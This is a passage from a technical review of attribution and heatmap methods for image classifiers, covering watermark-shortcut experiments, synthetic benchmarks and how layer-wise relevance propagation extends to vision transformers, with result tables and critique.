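Performance was measured as the probability that a network gives a random dog picture a higher "dog" score than a random cat picture. Networks trained with the informative mark scored 0.92 on new pictures where the mark followed the same pattern as in training, but only 0.79 when it was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks trained with the uninformative mark scored about 0.89 on every test set. Therefore, only the first group relied on the mark to identify the animal.

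Clark and colleagues then used integrated gradients and two LRP rules, but not LIME, to explain the same test pictures with and without the mark. They divided the average absolute score inside the mark by the average absolute score over the whole picture, so a result of 2 means the marked pixels got twice the average importance. The table gives the share of the variation in this measure that each factor explains (R²) and the average importance of the mark on cat pictures.

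| | Integrated gradients | LRP-epsilon | Alpha-beta (α = 2, β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R², mark present or not in the test picture | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| R², mark informative or uninformative in training | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Importance, informative in training | 1.89 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| Importance, uninformative in training | 1.72 | 1.76 | 1.77 |
| Importance, absent in training | 2.44 | 2.32 | 3.18 |

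The maps gave the mark nearly as much importance when it was useless as when it was a shortcut, and the most when the network had never encountered it. An edge detector that does not use the network gave it 1.79. Clark and colleagues conclude that the maps mostly reflect salience, or how much something stands out in the picture, rather than what the network learned.

The R² of at most 0.03 understates the effect of training. Half of the pictures behind it have no mark, and on those the maps of the two groups of networks hardly differ. The large gap between marked and unmarked pictures also adds variation that training does not explain. Among marked pictures alone, whether the mark was informative explains roughly 11% of the variation for integrated gradients, 15% for LRP-epsilon and 19% for alpha-beta, as estimated from the published means and standard errors. This is still too little for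 a user to tell from a bright watermark in one map whether the network has learned a shortcut.

In a second experiment, which is harder to dismiss, Clark and colleagues reversed the color code, so that 1 stood for dark and 0 for bright, and retrained the networks. The pictures looked the same, and the networks performed about as well as before, with a similar drop when the mark was no longer informative. But LRP-epsilon and integrated gradients now gave the marked area less importance than the same area without the mark, even in networks that relied on the mark.

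The likely reason is the multiplication by pixel values. LRP-epsilon is close to gradient times input, and integrated gradients used a baseline of zeros, which represents white under the reversed code. A bright mark then has pixel values near zero, so it is assigned little importance. A user could overlook a real shortcut because of how a program stores colors. The alpha-beta rule still gave marked areas more importance than unmarked ones.

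Clark and colleagues found a similar pattern when they changed the brightness of whole pictures of animals and vehicles. All the methods in the table gave the lightness channel more importance in brighter pictures, whether or not brightness had been a clue to the class.

### What a highlighted watermark can mean

The main experiment's use of absolute values is a serious weakness. In the earlier example with contributions of +4 and −3, the signed scores sum to 1 but the absolute values sum to 7. A network that has learned to cancel out the watermark could produce large positive and negative scores inside the watermark that sum to almost zero, yet the watermark would be measured as highly important. Adebayo and colleagues' tests with random weights had already shown how much information the signs can hold.

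A network may also respond to a mark that is unrelated to the class. Networks trained without the mark scored 0.90 on unmarked pictures but 0.87 when half of the test pictures had it. The mark evidently affected their outputs, so a faithful map should highlight it.

Networks trained with the uninformative mark may use it as a suppressor, like the disturbance-only pixel in Kindermans and colleagues' example. Suppose the mark covers a dog's ear and part of the wall behind it. The wall pixels do not help to identify the dog on their own, but they show how much the mark brightens the picture, and the network can subtract that amount from the ear. Trying to correct the network so that it no longer uses those pixels could make it worse.

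Clark and colleagues use this possibility as part of their case against heatmaps. They want methods to mark a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the class, because someone looking for shortcuts needs to know whether that association exists. But a suppressor can strongly affect the model's output without being associated with the class. The main experiment shows convincingly that a highlighted watermark is not proof of a shortcut, but it does not establish that the map misrepresents the network.

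Measuring how much the mark changes each network's output would separate these readings. Clark and colleagues already have every test picture in both versions, so they could compare the change in the difference between the "dog" and "cat" logits with the signed total of the scores inside the mark, computed for the same difference. If the output hardly changes and the signed total is near zero, the maps record contributions that cancel, and taking absolute values caused the false alarm. If the output hardly changes but the signed total is large, the map is a poor guide to the effect of removing the mark. If the output changes a lot, the network does respond to the mark, whatever its role in training.

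To test for suppression, the researchers could make one more edit, erasing only the part of the mark that lies on the background and leaving the part on the animal. If the network uses the background part to correct for the part on the animal, its output should change more than when they erase the same part of a mark that does not touch the animal.

The finding about the horse classifier still holds, because the edited pictures confirmed it independently. That classifier was also not a neural network, so Clark and colleagues did not repeat the original case.

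### Questions about drawn objects

Researchers who generate a scene themselves know which object the correct answer depends on. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses computer-generated pictures of three to ten geometric shapes on a gray surface. A network receives a picture and a question such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" For each of 39,761 simple questions, the answer depends on one object, and the correct map is assumed to lie on that object.

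Arras and colleagues tested LRP and integrated gradients, but not LIME. The table gives the share of the map's total that falls on the target object. It also gives the share of the top-ranked pixels that fall there, where the number of top-ranked pixels equals the number of pixels in the object. The last column gives the share of the total that falls on any object.

| Method | Total on target | Top pixels on target | Total on any object |
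|---|---|---|---|
| LRP (z-plus, bounded-pixel rule at the input) | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| z-plus in every layer | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Integrated gradients, average-color baseline | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

LRP clearly outperforms integrated gradients on the target object, and also on more complex questions that involve several objects. When the relevant objects in those questions are defined most strictly, LRP assigns them 0.82 of its total attribution and integrated gradients assigns them 0.67.

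The assumption behind the scores is more plausible here than for boxes drawn on photographs, because the plain background contains no clues about the class. Arras and colleagues tested this assumption with questions about color, which can be answered only from the object itself, and the scores hardly changed (0.87 for LRP and 0.70 for integrated gradients). They acknowledge that shadows outside the object could help with questions about shape.

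To find the tiny cyan sphere, the network has to distinguish it from the other objects, so a faithful map might assign them some relevance and so score less than perfectly. Nearly all the relevance that integrated gradients places outside the target falls on other objects rather than the background. The benchmark counts this as an error without testing whether the network used those objects.

The researchers also chose each method's settings on the benchmark itself, including the best of ten ways to combine the color channels, which a user who has only a photograph can't do. Integrated gradients put 0.71 of its total on the target with a gray baseline but only 0.27 with a black one. The method gives little or no weight to pixels close to the baseline color. This hid the black parts of the killer whale, but it improves the score here because the background is gray. LRP was sensitive to its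 settings too, and performed very poorly with LRP-epsilon in every layer.

Z-plus does well on this benchmark despite the proof that it loses information about later layers. Arras and colleagues suggest that the problem may become severe only in much deeper networks than theirs, which has 12 layers. Another explanation is that the question, as an input to the network, changes the activations that LRP uses. The benchmark also explains only the network's chosen answer and never compares the maps for two answers to the same question, so a method could highlight the cyan sphere equally for "metal" and "rubber" and still get full marks.

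### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, test this dependence on the class. They drew 50 artificial bird species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. They can render any bird again with one part missing, which leaves no gray patch or hole. They also randomly removed parts from half of the training pictures, so that birds with missing parts would be familiar to the network.

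The benchmark compares a map with the network's behavior in three ways, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

- **Important parts** combines several checks. For example, keeping only the parts that the map marks as important should preserve the prediction, removing them should change it, and the map should not mark parts that have little effect.
- **Order of parts** compares the parts' scores with the drop in the logit when each part is missing. It equals 1/2 + ρ/2, where ρ is the average rank correlation, so an unrelated order scores 0.5.
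- **Class-specific parts** uses two other species that each share a different pair of parts with the bird. The map for each species should favor its own pair. Guessing again scores 0.5.

Hesse and colleagues ran integrated gradients and LIME on several networks. They tested LRP only in a form designed for vision transformers, but gradient times input can be used as a rough substitute for LRP-0 on convolutional networks.

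| Network | Method | Important parts | Order of parts | Class-specific parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Integrated gradients | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| VGG-16 | Integrated gradients, absolute values | 0.97 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| VGG-16 | LIME | 0.91 | – | – |
| VGG-16 | Gradient times input | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-50 | Integrated gradients, absolute values | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
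| ResNet-50 | LIME | 0.86 | – | – |
| ResNet-50 | Gradient times input | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.80 |

LIME and integrated gradients are about equally good at finding the important parts. LIME's zeros on the other two measures in the published table stand for undefined values, but they lower its overall average to about 0.3. Hesse and colleagues used only LIME's display of selected regions, which marks each pixel as important or not. They could have used LIME's coefficients to rank the parts as well.

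Taking absolute values makes integrated gradients worse at separating the classes on both networks. This supports the objection to Clark and colleagues' measure, since the signs of the attributions help show which class a part of the image is evidence for.

The weakest result is the ordering of the parts by importance. A score of 0.67 means an average rank correlation of only 0.34, and 0.59 means 0.18. Integrated gradients can therefore find most of the parts that matter but rank them poorly.

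Some of this gap may come from the test. Its known answer is the effect of removing one part at a time, and it has no known answer for composition. Hesse and colleagues state that using removal effects this way assumes a simplified model that handles each part separately. In the running example, the test would count any credit for x₂ as a mistake.

### Grids with disconnected images

A grid test uses photographs instead of artificial scenes. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) arrange four photographs in a two-by-two grid and generate an explanation for the class in one of them. The score is the share of positive attribution that falls on the correct photograph. A map with the same positive attribution everywhere scores 0.25.

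In the basic version, the four photographs show different classes, and the network classifies each one correctly on its own with at least 99% confidence. The test assumes that only the photograph of the class being explained contains evidence for it, which can be false. In a grid with two breeds of dog, features of one dog raised the score for the other breed, so a map that highlighted both dogs was not necessarily wrong.

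Rao and colleagues therefore built a stricter version called DiFull. It passes each photograph through the convolutional layers separately and gives each its own classification layer, so no photograph can affect another's output. Two of the four photographs show the same class, which exposes methods that highlight everything typical of the class whether or not the network used it.

DiFull needs no assumption about which features the network prefers, but it is too easy a test to distinguish the three methods compared here. Integrated gradients gives a disconnected pixel exactly zero, because the output's derivative with respect to that pixel is zero along the whole path. LRP also gives it zero, because relevance passes only through connections. Masking a disconnected region does not change the output, so LIME's coefficient for that region should be zero apart from sampling error. Grad-CAM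 can fail the test, because it averages gradients over all positions before it weights the activations. DiFull also does not show which pixels matter within the correct photograph.

An intermediate version, DiPart, keeps the separate classification layers but lets information cross between photographs where a neuron's receptive field spans the border. This is closer to an ordinary network, but the right answer is somewhat less certain.

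In the 2022 study, Rao and colleagues ran integrated gradients on VGG-11 and ResNet-18, with 2,000 maps for each version of the test. They added LIME and LRP only in their follow-up. Smoothing the integrated gradients maps improved their localization considerably, though the size of the improvement depended on the network. Some differences between methods nearly disappeared when the researchers applied the methods at the same layer, because explaining only the last few layers is easier than tracing a prediction back to the pixels.

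## Whether the comparison carries over to vision transformers

Most tests so far used convolutional networks, but many newer image classifiers are vision transformers. LIME and integrated gradients run on these unchanged, because LIME needs only the outputs for masked images and integrated gradients needs only gradients. Layer-wise relevance propagation needs new rules because transformers contain operations that the rules for convolutional networks do not cover.

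### Patches and attention

ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, cuts a 224 by 224 pixel image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. It converts each patch into a list of numbers called a token and adds numbers that encode the patch's position. An extra class token gathers information from the patches, and the network computes the logits from its final value.

Tokens exchange information through attention. The network uses learned weights to compute a query q, a key k and a value v for each token. To update a token with query q, it computes

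zᵢ = q·kᵢ/√d,

aᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ),

o = Σᵢ aᵢvᵢ,

where i runs over the tokens and d is the length of each key. The score zᵢ measures how well token i matches the query. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output o is the weighted average of the values. Ordinary layers then process each token separately. Layer normalization keeps the numbers in a steady range by subtracting a token's average from each of its entries and dividing by their standard deviation.

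### Three operations that break conservation

The LRP rules for convolutional networks assume fixed weights, but attention multiplies an attention weight aᵢ by a value vᵢ, and both depend on the image. LRP-0 can treat vᵢ as the fixed weight and pass all the relevance to aᵢ, or treat aᵢ as the fixed weight and pass it all to vᵢ. Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024) prove in *AttnLRP* that doing both doubles the total relevance.

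Layer normalization makes relevance disappear when it is computed as gradient times input. It turns both (3, 1) and (6, 2) into (1, −1). Because scaling a token doesn't change the output, the derivatives multiplied by the token's entries add up to zero. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) rewrites gradient times input as a form of LRP to find the layers where relevance is lost. With the usual settings, a constant term in the normalization step absorbs more than 99% of the relevance.

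The softmax also has a constant part. If all the scores are zero, it still gives each of n tokens a weight of 1/n, which does not come from the scores, much as a bias does not come from any pixel. Some earlier rules assigned this part to the scores anyway, so a score of zero could receive relevance, and the next step then divided by that zero. On a language model, Achtibat and colleagues found that such rules produced relevance values as large as 10¹⁵, while their own method's values stayed between −4 and 4.

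### Two ways through the attention step

AttnLRP has a separate rule for each of these operations:

- At the softmax, it uses a first-order expansion around the actual scores and lets the constant part keep its share: R(zᵢ) = zᵢ · (R(aᵢ) − aᵢ · Σⱼ R(aⱼ)).
- At a product, each factor gets half of the relevance. Shapley values give the same split if zero stands for absence, because the product vanishes when either factor is missing.
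- At a normalization, it treats the standard deviation as a fixed number, so the division passes relevance on unchanged. In the token (3, 1), the first output is then 0.5·3 − 0.5·1 = 1, and LRP-0 gives the two entries 1.5 and −0.5.

*XAI for Transformers* introduced a simpler approach that treats the attention weights as fixed too. Attention then becomes a linear layer, and all the relevance passes through the values. The attention scores get none, so the map cannot show why the network attended to one patch and not another.

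Suppose a token attends to two patches, one with a score of 2.1 and a value of 4, and the other with a score of 1 and a value of 0. The attention weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so the output is 3, which is also the relevance to divide.

| Destination of the relevance | AttnLRP | Attention held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Value of patch 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Value of patch 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Score of patch 1 | 0.79 | 0 |
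| Score of patch 2 | −0.38 | 0 |
| Constant part of the softmax | 1.09 | 0 |

Patch 2 adds nothing to the output directly, but it takes a quarter of the attention. Without the patch, the output would be 4. AttnLRP assigns negative relevance to the patch's attention score, while the fixed-attention approach assigns the patch zero relevance.

However, the sign is less informative than it looks, because a softmax depends only on the differences between scores, while the rule multiplies by the scores themselves. If both scores were 2 lower, the weights and the output would stay the same, but the rule would assign +0.38 to the score of patch 2.

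AttnLRP also loses over a third of the relevance in this example. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) measured the loss on real networks, where 29% of the relevance remained with the softmax rule and 82% with attention held fixed. But on the standard transformer ViT-B, the softmax rule produced maps that located the object better than those made with attention held fixed.

You and colleagues, who had criticized the even split because it depends on the order of multiplication, also compared both approaches with the effect of removing one word at a time from texts given to the language model BERT. On short movie reviews, the correlation with the removal effects was 0.52 with attention held fixed and 0.22 for AttnLRP. On longer reviews, the two were almost equal, at 0.26 and 0.25. The improvement on short reviews came mostly from the middle and later layers. These results give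 reason to doubt that sending relevance through the softmax always helps, but they concern text, and the effect of removing a word is not the same quantity as its share in a decomposition of the score.

### Where AttnLRP's advantage comes from

Achtibat and colleagues ran a deletion test on 3,200 ImageNet pictures. They replaced pixels with zeros, first in order from most to least relevant and then in the reverse order, and measured the area between the two logit curves. A larger area indicates a better explanation.

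| Method | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-16 | ViT-L-32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP with the gamma rule | 6.19 | 7.17 | 6.06 |
| Attention held fixed, gamma rule | 6.06 | 6.97 | 5.99 |
| Attention held fixed, LRP-epsilon | 2.53 | 4.96 | 4.07 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | 4.35 | 4.90 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 0.96 | 1.45 |
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.98 |
| Random order | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Most of the gain comes from the gamma rule in the ordinary layers. On ViT-B-16, using it instead of LRP-epsilon raises the score by 3.53, while the new treatment of attention adds only 0.13. Achtibat and colleagues call the gain from the attention treatment minimal for standard vision transformers and recommend skipping the softmax when speed matters. The full AttnLRP rules made a much larger difference in language models with more kinds of nonlinear layers.

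LRP-epsilon with fixed attention does worse than KernelSHAP on two of the three networks, even though KernelSHAP uses only the network's outputs. To do better, Achtibat and colleagues had to search for settings, and they chose γ = 0.25 for the convolution that creates the tokens, 0.05 for most other linear layers, and LRP-epsilon inside the attention blocks. They warn that other models may need different values.

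The comparison is also somewhat unfair to integrated gradients, which ran with 20 steps, the fewest its inventors recommend. More steps might narrow the gap but seem unlikely to close a fourfold difference. The test did not include LIME. The most similar method tested was KernelSHAP, which weights the masked copies differently.

Published scores for attention-fixed propagation can also depend on how much of the network the method covers. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) reports that early implementations applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the layers that process each token separately.

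The feed-forward layers in vision transformers usually use a smooth activation function instead of ReLU, so results for gradient times input are a poorer guide to LRP on transformers than on ordinary convolutional networks.

### Thirteen methods on eight networks

In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) ran 13 attribution methods on one convolutional network and seven transformers to explain the predicted class in 1,000 ImageNet pictures. Their main test was the pointing game, with a box around the object as the target. The boxes covered 59% of the picture on average, so a random point should score 0.59, and it scored 0.61.

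They also measured instability by changing each picture slightly three times and recording the largest relative change in the map. Lower is better.

| Network | Integrated gradients, pointing | LIME, pointing | Integrated gradients, instability | LIME, instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (convolutional) | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 1.31 |
| ViT-B/16 (attention over the whole image) | 0.64 | 0.87 | 1.11 | 1.68 |
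| Swin-B (attention within windows) | 0.66 | 0.86 | 1.11 | 1.90 |
| PVT-v2 (attention to a coarser grid) | 0.64 | 0.86 | 1.09 | 1.79 |
| MaxViT-S (windows and a sparse grid) | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.21 | 3.18 |
| MobileViT-v2 (convolutions and attention) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 1.50 |
| EfficientViT-B1 (attention without softmax) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 1.27 |
| EfficientViT-B2 (the same, larger) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.75 | 1.63 |

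AttnLRP ran only on ViT-B/16, where it scored 0.83 in the pointing game and 0.93 for instability. On that network, it located the object nearly as well as LIME and was more stable than either LIME or integrated gradients.

A ranking of the methods on a convolutional network is a weak guide to which will work on a transformer. Integrated gradients did about as well as LIME on ResNet-50 but barely better than a random point on four of the transformers. It did better on the other three. Across the eight networks, the methods' rankings had an average correlation of 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, the correlation was 0.17.

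LIME was less stable than integrated gradients on seven of the eight networks. The experiment used a fixed random seed, so differences in LIME's random masks are probably not the main cause. A slight change to the image can move the borders between superpixels, which may change the scores of whole regions.

In this benchmark, an explanation took 57 milliseconds with AttnLRP, 480 with integrated gradients and 1,488 with LIME. The AttnLRP figure comes from ViT-B/16 alone and the others are averages over all eight networks, but the 26-fold difference between LIME and AttnLRP is too large for the difference in networks to explain.

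### What the pointing game leaves out

The pointing game uses only one pixel of each map, and LIME's result can again depend on how the test breaks ties. The researchers also took absolute values before scoring, so a hit may come from strong evidence against the predicted class.

A stricter measure was the share of the attribution inside the object's exact outline. A random map scores 0.18, and no method scored more than 0.60. On Swin-B, Grad-CAM scored a perfect 1.00 in the pointing game but 0.51 on this measure. The researchers did not compute it for integrated gradients, LIME or AttnLRP, so we don't know how much of their attribution lies on the object.

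The benchmark provides almost no evidence about faithfulness. One test removed sets of 224 pixels and checked whether sets with higher attribution caused a larger drop in the output. All the average correlations were between −0.07 and 0.09, and a statistical test found no significant difference between the methods. In the HiLRP paper, Nishankar and colleagues explain this result by saying that modern transformers are robust to missing regions. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the correlations were just as close to zero on ResNet-50. A simpler reason is that 224 pixels are less than half a percent of the picture, so removing them hardly changes any network's output. Achtibat and colleagues removed many more pixels and found large differences between methods on the same type of transformer.

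### Rules that cover new designs

AttnLRP ran on only one network in the benchmark because it had no published rules for the attention used in the other six transformers. Two later methods are meant to work without new rules for each design.

DynamicLRP, the method in *Always Keep Your Promises*, has rules for 47 elementary operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication. These rules covered 99.92% of the 31,465 operations in 15 networks, including speech and text models, without network-specific code. On a deletion-based measure of faithfulness, DynamicLRP scored 1.77 on VGG, compared with 1.69 for a specialized LRP implementation, and the two were equivalent on a vision transformer.

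High coverage means that nearly every operation has a rule, but some of those rules may be poor. For a sum a + b, the paper proposes dividing relevance in proportion to |a| and |b|. Bach and colleagues had rejected this kind of division in the linear case because it hides which input lowers the output. Residual connections are sums, so the choice of rule matters in every transformer block.

HiLRP is for hierarchical transformers, which merge neighboring patches into larger ones as the picture moves through the network. It sorts their operations into four types:

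1. Linear maps use the gamma rule. Merging four patches is one of these, since the network joins their tokens into one list and multiplies it by fixed weights.
2. Products hold one factor fixed and pass all the relevance to the other, as in the fixed-attention approach.
3. Normalizations treat the divisor as fixed.
4. Rearrangements, such as dividing patches into windows, carry each number's relevance to its new position.

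If every step conserves relevance, the whole sequence does too. A network built from these four types therefore needs no new derivation, although someone still has to label each part by type.

Nishankar and colleagues compared HiLRP with AttnLRP on five networks that have operations AttnLRP does not cover. For those operations, AttnLRP's software falls back on plain gradients. The table gives the sum of the pixel scores as a fraction of the logit (1 would be exact) and the pointing-game score on 100 pictures.

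| Network | AttnLRP, sum | AttnLRP, pointing | HiLRP, sum | HiLRP, pointing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 3.08 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.96 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.00 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| MaxViT-S | 0.00 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 0.96 |

The AttnLRP maps highlighted the object even when their pixel scores summed to zero or to three times the logit. Such a map can still rank pixels, but it does not divide the prediction among them. Comparing the sum of the pixel scores with the logit would reveal this problem, which does not show in the map's appearance or its pointing score.

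HiLRP also fails this check, but less badly. In a high-precision test, its rules conserve relevance almost exactly between tokens, but on real networks the gamma rule in the first convolutional layers changes the total. On EfficientViT-B1, only 13% of the logit reaches the pixels. The paper calls HiLRP "conservation-valid", but this applies only at the token level, not to the heatmap a user sees.

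Nishankar and colleagues also compared maps with estimated Shapley values for image segments on 50 pictures. On EfficientViT-B2, the rank correlation with these values was 0.42 for HiLRP, 0.28 for integrated gradients and 0.08 for Grad-CAM. On a small version of Swin, it was 0.53 for HiLRP, 0.19 for integrated gradients and 0.52 for Grad-CAM. This comparison is better evidence than the pointing game because it uses the whole ranking of regions and the network's own responses. It did not include LIME, which would probably do fairly well because, like Shapley values, it measures the effects of removing regions.

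On the plain ViT-B, HiLRP scored 0.70 in the pointing game, below AttnLRP at 0.78 and LIME at 0.87. In the August benchmark, by some of the same researchers, AttnLRP had scored 0.83 on the same network. Almost all the scores for the other methods are identical in the two papers, although one reports using 1,000 pictures and the other 100 for its full comparison. Chance could easily produce LIME's lead of 0.04 over AttnLRP in the benchmark with 100 pictures, but not with 1,000.

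Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that LRP methods for transformers had ignored the numbers that encode position, and that ignoring them violates conservation. These numbers do not come from any pixel, so they raise the same problem as biases.

### What LRP gains from the extra rules

The new rules make LRP usable on a plain vision transformer. AttnLRP scored between 24% and 65% higher than KernelSHAP on the removal test, depending on the network, and took a small fraction of the time that methods based on masked copies need. It can also assign relevance to units inside the attention blocks, which LIME cannot do. These are good reasons to use it for someone with many pictures to explain, access to the weights, and a network for which tested rules exist.

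The case for LRP is weaker for a new design. LIME scored above chance on every network in the benchmark without adaptation, and integrated gradients could at least be computed on all of them. LRP first requires choosing propagation rules, and the choice affects both the relevance map and its total. On EfficientViT-B2, for example, the total relevance in HiLRP changed strongly with γ, which the theory does not determine.

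The extra rules also weaken the argument that LRP follows the network's own computation. Holding the attention weights fixed leaves out how the network computes them, while the softmax rule includes that step but loses most of the relevance. On standard vision transformers the two approaches score almost the same on the removal test, so the test gives little reason to prefer the softmax rule, even though it covers more of the computation.
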